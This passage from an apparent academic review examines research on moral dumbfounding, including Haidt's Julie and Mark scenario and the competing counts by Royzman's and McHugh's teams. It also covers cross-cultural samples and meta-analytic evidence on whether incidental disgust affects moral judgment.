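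That correction depends on a contestable decision about what counts as a reason. "They are related" could be an empty restatement or, as Royzman and colleagues would read it, shorthand for a rule against sex between relatives. The computer task had no way to ask what the participant meant, as an interviewer could have, or to challenge reasons that an interviewer would have disputed, such as one student's remark that contraception doesn't always work. This probably explains part of the gap between the interviews and the computer tasks, since a participant at a computer needs to give only one reason, and nobody will question it.

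The computer tasks also weakened the contrast between the stories. In the interviews, the siblings and Jennifer produced 29 dumbfounded responses, against three for Heinz and Paul. In the students' version of the third study, counting only admissions, the totals were 32 for the siblings and Jennifer and 27 for Heinz and Paul. *Moral Dumbfounding* accepts the interviews as a successful replication but doubts that the online studies worked, because participants may have rushed through them. Careless clicking would blur the differences between stories. McHugh offers another explanation, that people deliberate more when somebody is arguing with them. In that case, deliberation would partly explain the difference between taboo and other stories, which we would not expect if these judgments were purely intuitive.

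### China, India and the Middle East

All of these samples were Western or probably mostly Western. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, showed the critical slide to samples from China and India and to a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They counted only people who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" as dumbfounded, because critics read declarations as appeals to a norm.

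For the mixed group, they replaced the stories about the siblings and Jennifer with two less offensive ones from the 1993 study. In one, a family's dog is killed by a car and the family cooks and eats it. In the other, a man promises his dying mother that he will keep visiting her grave, but he doesn't. The table gives the percentage of people who condemned the act while admitting they had no reason, alongside the same indicator from the earlier studies. The mixed group's percentages are based on the 210 to 225 people who answered about each story.

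| Sample | Heinz | Footbridge | Siblings | Jennifer | Broken promise | Eating the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish interviews (31) | 0% | 10% | 32% | 26% | – | – |
| Irish students, computer (72) | 18% | 19% | 25% | 19% | – | – |
| MTurk (101) | 12% | 16% | 16% | 19% | – | – |
| China (42) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% | – | – |
| India (181) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% | – | – |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (210–225) | 14% | 23% | – | – | 10% | 19% |

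Another 123 Chinese students read only Jennifer's story, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. Across all the stories they read, 50% of the 42 Chinese participants, 49% of the Indian participants and 39% of the mixed group were dumbfounded at least once.

The footbridge case had the highest rate of dumbfounding in both India and the mixed group. This counts against the view that only disgusting or taboo acts cause dumbfounding, because pushing a man off a bridge obviously harms him, which is an easy reason to give. The result fits better with McHugh and colleagues' view that people learn moral judgments much as they learn to categorise other things. But the counterarguments may have persuaded some participants that saving five lives answers the obvious objection. They might then have chosen "I can't think of a reason" to mean that they no longer trusted the reason they had.

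Dumbfounding rates vary between stories partly because more people condemn some acts than others. The broken promise has the lowest rate in the mixed group, at 10%, but 159 of the 225 people who answered saw nothing wrong with what the son did. Of the 66 who condemned him, 22 (a third) could not give a reason. By the same calculation, 24% of those who condemned the family for eating their dog were dumbfounded. Among people who condemned the act, the broken promise therefore has the highest rate of dumbfounding in this group.

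The rates for the siblings' story are more uniform when we count only people who still condemned Julie and Mark on the critical slide. Of these, 30% of the Irish students, 30% of the Chinese, 30% of the Indians and 23% of the MTurk participants admitted to having no reason. The Chinese figure is only seven people out of 23, so the close agreement is probably partly luck.

McHugh and colleagues found that each rate was significantly greater than zero. That test is easy to pass, since a few inattentive people picking among three options would be enough. The samples also came largely through universities, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English, so the results are weak evidence about China, India or the Middle East as a whole. They do show that the response isn't confined to Western students.

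### The same people, counted three ways

Henderson's own study, an online replication with 116 people in New Zealand, shows especially clearly how much the rate of dumbfounding depends on how it is measured. On the critical question, 15 participants (12.9%) said that the siblings had done something wrong but they couldn't think why. When Henderson excluded everyone who agreed with a ready-made statement that the act might do harm, the number fell to zero. When three researchers instead read participants' written explanations and counted everyone whose explanation contained a logical fallacy, the number rose to 60 (51.7%). Many of those 60 had said they knew why incest was wrong, but gave as their reason that it was incest.

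The choice of measure also affects who seems to be dumbfounded. More religious participants were somewhat less likely to admit to having no reason for condemning the siblings, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). When the researchers judged the participants' explanations instead, they found no sign of a difference. Religious people may have been more confident that they had a reason, without being better at giving one. Even trained judges can struggle to agree on what counts as a reason. Henderson's three coders disagreed so much about the broken promise that he left it out of that analysis.

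There is no single rate of moral dumbfounding, even for the Julie and Mark scenario. Published estimates range from zero to 75%, mostly because researchers differ in how they decide that someone has no reason. The interviews and participants' admissions do show that some people keep condemning an act while saying they can't explain why. In computer-based studies, these people are usually a minority of those who condemn the act.

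A low rate of dumbfounding is consistent with Haidt's model, however, because the model implies that most people should come up with some reason afterwards. McHugh and colleagues make the same point about their own low rates. A high rate wouldn't refute the rationalists either, if people can have reasons that they fail to put into words or give up defending under pressure. To decide between the two views, researchers need to know whether the people who say they have no reason really have none.

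## Do dumbfounded people really lack reasons?

The argument that leads from dumbfounding to intuitionism has roughly this form:

1. People go on condemning Julie and Mark after an interviewer has answered their arguments.
2. By then, they have no reason for condemning them.
3. If their verdict had rested on reasons, they would have dropped it once they had none left.
4. So their verdict rests on something else, namely an intuition.
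5. Most other moral judgments arise in the same way.

Step 4 is supposed to follow from premises 1 to 3, and step 5 is a generalisation. Most critics have attacked premise 2. Step 4 follows only if people hold no reason at all, because a reason someone holds but doesn't mention could still have led to her verdict.

Royzman and colleagues use two imaginary officemates to illustrate how much it takes to show that someone is dumbfounded. Bernie gives Cassie a can of tuna, and she declines it because it has no dolphin-free label. He explains that it contains skipjack, a kind of tuna that dolphins don't swim with. Cassie understands the explanation but still refuses. She is unreasonable only if she believes Bernie and has no other objection, such as a private rule against accepting gifts from colleagues.

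### Do people keep their verdict?

Dumbfounded people mostly do lack reasons. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) describes three online studies that presented 723 people with the siblings' story and then with counterarguments. Before the counterarguments, 545 participants rated what the siblings did as wrong, and afterwards 510 still did. In interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 19 people condemned the siblings and then heard arguments in their defense, and none changed their minds.

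A few of these answers may not express a moral judgment. One of Royzman's students answered that the act was "not OK" and later explained that he was only describing the prevailing norm, which he didn't share. But there is no sign that many people answer this way, so premise 1 is fairly safe.

### Do people believe that nobody got hurt?

To find out whether readers accept that the siblings did no harm, Royzman and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to rate four of the story's claims from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (mean rating 83). They doubted that the siblings would never have sex again (37), that the relationship wouldn't suffer (25), and that the night would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four claims below 40, and 16 of the 24 rated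 at least one at 10 or lower.

People can judge a story on its own terms even if they find it far-fetched, as they do with fairy tales. Royzman and colleagues reply that people are bad at setting aside what they already believe. They cite a 1980 study by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who gave participants made-up cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then thoroughly discredited this evidence, but participants went on judging almost as if the link were real. If people can't discard a belief about firefighters they acquired minutes earlier, they will probably struggle to set aside lifelong beliefs about incest.

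Haidt could still say that the interviewer's job was to remove such doubts. So Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, using a modified version of the 2000 procedure. The 21 who condemned the siblings received a printed list of five reasons. Two were that the act would harm the siblings or people close to them, two were that it could have harmed them, and one was the danger of inbreeding. Students could pick any number of these and add their own. A sixth option was that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The interviewer then went through the siblings' precautions, concluded that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked the students again for their verdict and reasons.

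The interviews seemed to produce a great deal of dumbfounding. The average number of listed reasons that students gave fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 chose the sixth option, two of them before hearing the counterargument. Several frowned or said they were confused. But when the interviewer then asked the students what they believed, none of the 21 could believe that the night would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that it would leave the siblings' relationship unharmed.

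Students also gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't challenged. The fact that nobody got hurt doesn't rebut the objection that somebody could have been, which is why we can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. It doesn't rebut an appeal to a rule against incest either. Of the ten students who had appealed to a moral rule or to the inherent wrongness of the act, seven still went on to say they had no strong reason.

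When the interviewer pointed out the conflict to 17 students, all agreed they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Six couldn't explain why they had done so. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur.

This is strong evidence that people in such interviews sometimes say they have no reason when they do. It is weaker evidence about what produced their verdicts. People who say they have no *strong* reason also admit less than people who say they have none, and the researchers supplied the harm-based reasons themselves.

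Five of the seven students who didn't condemn the siblings also couldn't believe that the night would have no bad consequences, so this doubt alone doesn't lead people to condemn the act. Doubts about the relationship separated the two groups much better. Of the 21 students who condemned the siblings, 19 had such doubts, compared with only one of the other seven.

### From 53 students to one

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who are really dumbfounded. They asked 53 students for a verdict on the siblings and waited four weeks before asking about two possible reasons for condemning them. One was harm. The other was the view that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. The long gap made it less likely that students would choose their later answers to fit their verdict. The count then went as follows:

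- Of the 53 students, 36 condemned the siblings.
- Only 14 of the 53 had neither reason, meaning that they believed the act was harmless and also thought that breaking a norm is wrong only when it harms someone.
- Of these 14, ten had said that the act was OK and four had condemned it.
- The researchers interviewed the four, and one of them remained dumbfounded.

The interviewer asked the four students to review their earlier answers and pointed out the inconsistency if they didn't notice it. One woman withdrew her condemnation of the siblings. Another kept it but gave up the principle that acts are wrong only if they cause harm. The third student was the man who had only been describing the prevailing norm. The fourth admitted that his answers were inconsistent but didn't change any of them. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the rate of dumbfounding was one in 53, or 1.9%, which does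 not differ significantly from zero.

McHugh and colleagues object that the figure before the interviews, four in 53, does differ significantly from zero. They also point out that telling people their answers conflict puts them under social pressure to be consistent. It is odd to use social pressure to remove dumbfounding after blaming social pressure for causing it. The objection about pressure applies to the two women, but the man had never condemned the siblings and did not belong in the count, so three in 53 is a fairer figure than four or one. And if the fourth student really was dumbfounded, dumbfounding exists regardless of the result of the significance test.

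Comparing students who had a reason with students who didn't is more informative than counting the dumbfounded ones. Of the 39 students who had at least one of the two reasons, 32 (82%) condemned the siblings, compared with four of the 14 (29%) who had neither. Rationalists would expect this difference, but intuitionists can explain it too, if people who feel that an act is wrong also come to believe that it does harm.

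### Rules, purity and risk

Of the 53 students, 20 defended their verdict with what Haidt would call an unsupported declaration, such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong." Royzman and colleagues read such declarations as appeals to a rule, for two reasons. Four weeks later, these 20 students were more likely than the others to say that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. And in the earlier interviews, all six students who made similar declarations restated them as appeals to a rule when the interviewer asked them to elaborate.

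McHugh and colleagues answer that putting an intuition into words is different from giving a reason for it. Both sides have a point. A rule against incest covers many other cases, so unlike "what they did was wrong," it is a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. But we can still ask why anyone should accept the rule, and a person might accept it just because incest feels wrong. Royzman and colleagues asked the students who thought that breaking norms is inherently wrong to give a further reason. The most common answer, at about 71%, was that breaking norms has bad consequences for people in general.

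Haidt's later work treats purity as a moral concern, and one item on his questionnaire is that people shouldn't do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed." Royzman and colleagues complain that the interviewers in the 2000 study dismissed disgust as a reason and so ruled out the words some people would need to state their reasons. Guglielmo's *Unfounded dumbfounding* (2018) makes a related criticism. According to its subtitle, harm and purity undermine the evidence.

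The philosopher Daniel Jacobson had made a similar case in 2012, without experiments. He called the contraception in the story a red herring, because the real danger is that the siblings will do irreparable damage to their relationship. He argued that their behaviour was reckless even if no harm came of it. He also defended the condemnation of Jennifer's cannibalism, arguing that fewer people would donate their bodies if they heard about it. In his view, participants who seem dumbfounded have given up arguing with an experimenter who has more authority than they do. Jacobson's reasons for condemning the acts are good ones, but a philosopher's ability to think of them doesn't show that participants had them in mind.

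Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, looked for evidence that ordinary people care about this kind of risk. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that not everyone would give the highest wrongness rating. They asked 238 Americans how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at .64 for the cousins and .42 for Jennifer, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Four other stories about taboo acts, including one about adult siblings who share one passionate kiss, gave correlations between .54 and .63.

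People who condemn the act because it was risky can accept everything in the story and still have a reason for their judgment. But risk can't be the whole explanation. As Stanley and colleagues note, driving sober to the grocery store also puts other people at risk, and we don't condemn it. Something must make the risk the cousins took seem unacceptable, and an intuitionist will say it is the feeling that sex between relatives is wrong.

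### Having a reason and judging because of it

McHugh and colleagues accept that most people will endorse a reason for condemning Julie and Mark if a researcher offers them one, but deny that this shows why people condemned the pair. In their example, John suggests going for a swim, and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!", endorsing a reason that had nothing to do with his decision.

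McHugh and colleagues therefore propose two further conditions before we attribute a verdict to a reason. The person should state the reason without prompting and apply it consistently to other cases. To test the first condition, they asked participants to explain their verdict in their own words immediately after the story, before seeing any counterarguments. They tested the second condition only for harm. In two of their three studies, they asked whether boxing is wrong, whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong, and how participants would rate two people doing something that might harm either of them.

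Participants again counted as dumbfounded if they admitted they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers then excluded people to whom they could attribute a reason for condemning the act. The table shows how many of the remaining participants were dumbfounded under each exclusion rule.

| Whom the researchers excluded | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
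| People who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| People who endorsed a reason and stated it unprompted | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but for harm only if they also applied it consistently | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

Royzman's team did not count people as dumbfounded if they endorsed a reason. By this rule, only 11 of the 723 people in the three studies were dumbfounded, or 1.5%, which is close to Royzman's one in 53. So the two teams largely agree about how people answer, but they disagree about whether endorsing a reason is enough to show that a person isn't dumbfounded.

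McHugh and colleagues defend their stricter conditions by looking at people who chose "There is nothing wrong." Royzman's rule excluded more than half of them (12 of 22, 20 of 36 and 66 of 125) for having a reason to condemn the act, even though they didn't condemn it. When McHugh and colleagues excluded only people who had also stated the reason unprompted, the numbers fell to 1, 3 and 7. They take this as evidence that the new rule is more accurate.

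The first set of numbers is a problem for Royzman's rule, since endorsing a reason evidently doesn't commit people to the verdict. The drop is much less convincing. People who see nothing wrong with the act and have to explain why are unlikely to write that it was harmful or broke a norm. Almost any rule that requires people to volunteer a reason for condemning the siblings would therefore produce a drop among those who don't condemn them, so the drop tells us little about whether the rule correctly classifies people who do.

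The requirement of consistency is too strict. In the second study, only one person met it for harm, by stating and endorsing harm as a reason against what the siblings did and rating all the risky activities as wrong. But someone can think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for one night of fun without thinking that rugby is wrong. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may follow more specific principles about harm.

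Stating a reason unprompted doesn't prove the reason caused the verdict either. An intuitionist would expect many participants to pass this test with a reason they thought of only after judging. A participant who fails it may still have judged for a reason she finds hard to put into words.

The same data also partly support the other side. Across the three studies, 129 people said they couldn't think of a reason, but 60 of them had already stated one in their own words and endorsed it when asked. Some of the 60 may only have written something like "it's just wrong," which the researchers counted here as an appeal to a norm. Others may have found the counterarguments convincing. But nobody was arguing with them in person, so pressure from an interviewer wasn't the only thing that led people to say they had no reason after giving one.

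### Do people drop a verdict when they lose their reasons?

Premise 3 has received less attention than premise 2, but it is at least as doubtful. The firefighter study is a counterexample from outside morality. Participants believed in a link between risk-taking and success because researchers had given them evidence for it, and they largely kept the belief after the evidence was discredited. People may likewise keep judging incest wrong after losing their reasons, so keeping a judgment without reasons doesn't show that it was never based on any.

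The 2000 report attributes to rationalists the principle that one "should not hold a judgment in the absence of reasons." This principle concerns how people ought to judge, and people may violate it even when they originally reached their judgment by reasoning. Violating it can also be sensible. Someone who once followed the proof of a theorem can reasonably go on believing the theorem after forgetting the proof. Similarly, a person who loses an argument to a well-prepared interviewer may have good reason to suspect that a better answer exists and that she will think of it later.

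McHugh and colleagues also observe that Haidt does not clearly separate the claim that reasons cause judgments from the claim that reasoning does. Someone who condemns the act because they immediately see that it is dangerous has a reason for their judgment, even though they did not reason their way to it.

Testing premise 3 directly would require people who had actually lost their reasons, and the interviews rarely produce them. In the second study by Royzman and colleagues, all 21 students who condemned the siblings still expected bad consequences at the end. They had withdrawn their reasons but still believed them, so we can't infer from their unchanged verdict what people do when their reasons are gone. The 14 students in the third study who had neither reason are closer to what the test requires. Most of them saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, but they may never have condemned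 it.

The generalisation in step 5 would need its own evidence even if the rest of the argument succeeded. Even if some people judge incest by intuition alone, they may judge theft, lying or unfair pay differently. Stanley and colleagues point out that researchers had looked for dumbfounding only in response to shocking taboo violations. Even for such violations, the rate of dumbfounding in Haidt and Hersh's study of sexual morality ranged from 7% to 60% across eight stories. Later studies found some dumbfounding about other kinds of act, but not consistently.

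### Does perceived harm come before or after the verdict?

Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have condemned the siblings first and inferred from this that the siblings would suffer. But they argue that the students sincerely believed in the harm, and so had a reason for their verdict, wherever the belief came from. This is a good reply to the claim that the students had no reasons, but it doesn't help rationalism, because a belief that arises from the verdict can't have produced the verdict.

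Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) ran experiments on acts that seem to have no victim, such as covering a Bible with feces, and found that people implicitly perceive harm in them. They conclude that judgments about these acts rest on harm. But people could perceive the harm either before or after they judge the act wrong, and the finding fits both. Royzman and colleagues describe it as evidence that people quickly and automatically infer harm from wrongness. In a later statement of the theory, Schein and Gray (2017) describe a loop in which perceived harm makes an act seem more immoral and perceived immorality makes it seem more harmful.

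Whether the theory is interesting also depends on what counts as harm. A critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accuses Gray and his colleagues of switching to a weak version of their hypothesis, in which harm includes harm to groups and institutions and even spiritual harm. If damage to someone's purity counts as harm, we learn little about whether people judge by consequences from finding that they see harm in every wrong.

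The best evidence that people perceive harm after judging an act wrong comes from Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*. Their first experiment confirmed that people see harm where a story describes none. Ninety-four British students rated stories about necrophilia, consensual incest and eating a steak grown from human cells. When a story had no bad consequences, students still rated the act as harmful to others, at 6.07 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant equal harm and benefit.

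In the second experiment, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla told students about a scientist who either did or did not break the taboo on eating human flesh. Half of the students had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered, and the rest only the numeral 1. If people presume harm to justify a verdict, remembering the long number should interfere with this. It did so for one kind of harm, since only students without the long number presumed that the harmless taboo act violated other people's rights. But students condemned the act just as much with the long number as without it. A third experiment with better-worded questions gave the same pattern.

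These students apparently didn't need to think that the scientist had violated anyone's rights to condemn her. That counts against the view that a belief about rights produced the verdict, and it fits Haidt's model well. But the effect concerned violations of rights, which Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla call symbolic harm. The worry that Julie and Mark will ruin their relationship is about a different kind of harm, and such a worry may come to mind with much less effort.

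There is also evidence that thinking about harm can strengthen the verdict. In their final experiment, Stanley and colleagues reminded some participants of three ways the cousins' night could have gone wrong, such as a pregnancy or their families finding out. Others read about three neutral ways it could have been different, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. The first group rated the act as more wrong, at 5.04 rather than 4.57 on a seven-point scale. For Jennifer's act, the ratings were 6.46 and 6.11. These differences are small, and participants who weren't reminded of harm still condemned both acts, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking about harm normally produces the verdict.

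Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by repeating the memory task with the siblings' story and asking about their relationship instead of anyone's rights. If people doing the memory task stopped expecting the relationship to suffer but condemned the siblings as much as before, the doubts that Royzman's students expressed would look like an afterthought. If people still had these doubts, they could be part of what people notice at once.

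The other half of the test would be to change the belief itself. Researchers could give some readers a longer and more convincing version of the story, which follows Julie and Mark into old age, still close and with their secret undiscovered, and give others a version that ends at the cabin. They would have to check that the longer version convinced its readers that no harm was done, a step the original interviews left out. If the verdict depends on a belief about harm, readers of the longer version should condemn the siblings less. If they condemned the siblings just as much and gave a reason other than harm, Haidt would have much better evidence than he got from the interviews of 2000.

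## Does emotion produce the verdict?

Haidt thinks people condemn Julie and Mark because they feel "a quick flash of revulsion" at the thought of incest, which makes them sense that something is wrong. Few psychologists doubt that incest disgusts people, but they disagree about whether the disgust causes the condemnation.

Disgust might cause the verdict, so that people who felt none would see nothing wrong. It might amplify a verdict reached in some other way, so that an act people would have called wrong anyway seems very wrong. Or it might follow from the verdict, as when someone feels sick after realising that a doctor has been abusing his patients. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, treat the first of these claims as the strongest and the last as the weakest. They explain that if anger only amplifies verdicts, an angry person will judge tax cheats more harshly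 but not poor dancers, because dancing badly breaks no moral rule.

### How to tell the three roles apart

If emotion played any of the three roles, people would feel more strongly about the acts they condemn more, so a correlation can't show which role it plays. According to Guglielmo, negative feelings predicted people's verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did in the 1993 study of harmless taboo violations. But Royzman and colleagues, using other stories, found that expected harm predicted verdicts better than disgust did. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge.

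But harsh moral judgment might cause disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, point out that we often encounter body odour or dog mess because somebody has broken a norm. Strict people may notice such things more, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also make people both stricter and more easily disgusted.

Researchers can test how disgust affects moral verdicts by inducing it with something unrelated to the act being judged. Suppose they expose half of their participants to a foul odor, then ask everyone to judge a politician who takes bribes and a student who picks topics for a meeting. If disgust can cause a moral verdict by itself, participants who smelled the odor should find fault even with the student. If disgust only amplifies existing verdicts, they should judge the politician more harshly but not the student.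 If disgust only follows from verdicts, the odor should make no difference.

Disgust suits this experiment better than anger. Anger usually involves the thought that someone has done wrong, so a researcher who makes people angry has probably given them a moral judgment too. Insects and rotting corpses can disgust people who don't think anyone has broken a rule.

Even if a disgusting smell doesn't change participants' moral judgments, revulsion at incest might still cause people to condemn it. Participants may realise that their disgust comes from the smell and discount it. Researchers therefore also need to study people whose emotions are weaker than normal. If emotion causes moral verdicts, these people should often see nothing wrong where others do. If emotion amplifies verdicts, these people should condemn the same acts less severely. If emotion only follows verdicts, they should judge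 like everyone else.

### Hypnosis, a dirty desk and a bitter drink

In the earliest published experiment of this kind, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often." Participants then read short stories about acts such as bribery, shoplifting and sex between second cousins. They judged the same act more immoral when the story contained the word that triggered their disgust.

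One of the stories described no offence, only a student-council representative choosing topics for upcoming meetings that would stimulate discussion. People whose version contained the disgusting word still judged this more harshly. Avramova and Inbar call the experiment arguably the strongest evidence that emotion can turn a neutral act into a moral offence, but the evidence about neutral acts comes from this one story. David and Olatunji (2011) later used conditioning instead of hypnosis to make people feel disgust at the word "part," and found that the word did not affect how wrong they judged transgressions to be.

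Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008), including Haidt, used simpler methods to induce disgust. Across four experiments, they used a novelty fart spray, a filthy desk, a writing task about a disgusting experience, and a clip from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a revolting toilet for his drugs. The spray made people judge various transgressions more harshly. The desk, the writing task and the film did so only for people who tend to pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In a pilot study, participants put their arms into a gooey substance, and their judgments didn't change. The researchers suggested that the source of the disgust was so obvious that people discounted the feeling.

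Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) reported a much larger effect. They told 57 people that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking, and gave each of them water, berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid. Participants then rated how wrong six acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who drank the bitters gave harsher ratings than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

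Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores typically vary. A d of 1.09 means that a randomly chosen bitters drinker would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78% of the time. But only 15 people in the analysis drank the bitters, so the estimate was very imprecise.

### Repeating the experiments

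Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), combined 11 attempts to repeat the drink experiment, with 1,137 participants at eight universities in the United States and Europe. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. The average wrongness rating was 70.7 for people who drank something bitter, 68.9 for those who drank water and 71.3 for those who drank something sweet.

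People found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7. In one analysis, they also judged significantly more harshly than people who drank water. But they were no harsher than people who had a sweet drink and felt hardly any disgust, so disgust is a poor explanation for the difference from water. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might have produced that difference. In the original study, the bitter drink had seemed to affect conservatives especially. Ghelfi and colleagues found no sign of this, although only 162 of their participants were conservative.

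A related experiment by Schnall and two other collaborators also failed to replicate. They had found that people who washed their hands after watching the *Trainspotting* scene judged moral violations less harshly. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated the experiment with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and found no difference. However, many of their participants gave the most extreme ratings available, which may have hidden a difference.

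### What an effect of 0.11 means

Landy and Goodwin searched for every experiment, published or unpublished, that induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged, either before or during a moral judgment. They found 50 that tested whether disgust makes condemnation harsher, and 13 sets of judgments about neutral acts. The table gives the average effects. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

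| Experiments | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| The 31 published ones | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| The 19 unpublished ones | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| The published ones, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| The 13 on neutral acts | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

In the largest of the drink replications, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a d of 0.11 would be a difference of about 1.5 points out of 100. A randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

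Even this small effect may be an artefact of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to get published more often than studies that don't. Among the published experiments, the less precise ones tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if small studies that found little or no effect had gone unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate how many studies were missing, and adding the estimated ten made the effect disappear.

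The correction for publication bias assumes that small experiments find larger effects because studies with weaker results are missing, but more disgusting materials in the small experiments might also explain the difference. The unpublished experiments had an average effect close to zero. They are more persuasive than the correction because nobody had to estimate their results.

Many of the experiments may also have given people something to disapprove of. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene might disapprove of the addict, and someone at a filthy desk might be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. One moral judgment would then influence another, and disgust might play no part. Landy and Goodwin therefore regard 0.11 as an upper bound. The same worry applies to the result for neutral acts, which is the main statistical support for the claim that disgust can cause a verdict by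 itself. That result also comes from few studies, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

Landy and Goodwin calculate that disgust explains about 0.3% of the variation in these moral judgments. This figure depends on how strongly the experiments disgusted people, and it covers only disgust unrelated to the act they were judging, so it is not an estimate of how much emotion matters to morality overall.

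### Is disgust stronger in some conditions?

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues defended the original experiments in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, Schnall's group proposed that disgusting tastes are especially powerful, and that disgust has more influence on people who don't suspect it is linked to their moral judgments. Landy and Goodwin replied briefly in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

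Landy and Goodwin found larger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures, and almost none when people only imagined or remembered something disgusting. But Ghelfi and colleagues note that the evidence for taste came largely from the experiment by Eskine and colleagues, which they could not reproduce. Their data also don't support the point about suspicion. Among participants with no idea what the study was about, those who drank something bitter gave an average rating of 72.4, compared with 67.9 for water, but disgust doesn't explain the difference, because those who drank something sweet gave 72.2. Johnson and colleagues (2016) looked for a stronger effect among people who attend closely to their bodies, and didn't find one.

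The evidence on smells is still mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, tested 36 students in Guangzhou three times, two weeks apart, with a fishy smell, a strawberry smell or plain water in front of them. The students condemned acts of cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. The smells did not affect their judgments of acts such as drinking urine.

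This result is surprising if disgust specifically drives judgments about purity. It doesn't establish that the bad smell made people harsher, because the strawberry smell might have made them more lenient. Li and colleagues also tested 93 children aged 3 to 6 and found an effect only among the 4- to 5-year-olds. An effect found in only one of several age groups needs replicating before it can support a strong conclusion.

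Other unpleasant experiences may affect moral judgment as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), participants judged various offences with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water group judged most severely. In a second experiment, the vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences, and the ice water had the opposite effect. Landy and Goodwin, however, found no overall difference between purity violations and other offences.

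There is better evidence that anger carries over from one judgment to another. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed people a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager, then asked them about unrelated cases of careless or reckless harm. Among viewers told that the attacker had escaped justice, the angrier ones recommended harsher punishments. Anger made no difference among those told that he had been punished. So anger may make judgments harsher, but whether it did depended on what people believed about the first crime. Their unsatisfied wish for justice might explain the result just as well as their anger does.

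### People with altered emotions

According to Avramova and Inbar's review, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more willing to harm one person to save several, in cases like the footbridge, than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. This was an important exception to Haidt's earlier description of these patients as handling hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. In a later study, healthy people sweated more, a sign of stress, when they endorsed harming one person to save several, but patients with this damage didn't.

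These results suggest that an emotional aversion normally helps stop people from approving of the push, and Greene's brain imaging also supports this reading. But the patients could still condemn harmful acts, and they gave normal answers when an act did harm without saving anybody. One question asked whether a man may hire someone to rape his wife so that he can comfort her afterwards. If all condemnation came from emotion, and the damage had removed the relevant emotion, the patients should have had trouble with this case too. Their answers fit better with the view that emotion adds weight to one side when moral considerations conflict.

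Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the damaged region also helps people understand other minds and compare outcomes. As Avramova and Inbar point out, the patients may not have realised how shocking others would find their answers. Healthy people might sweat because they worry about what the experimenter will think of them.

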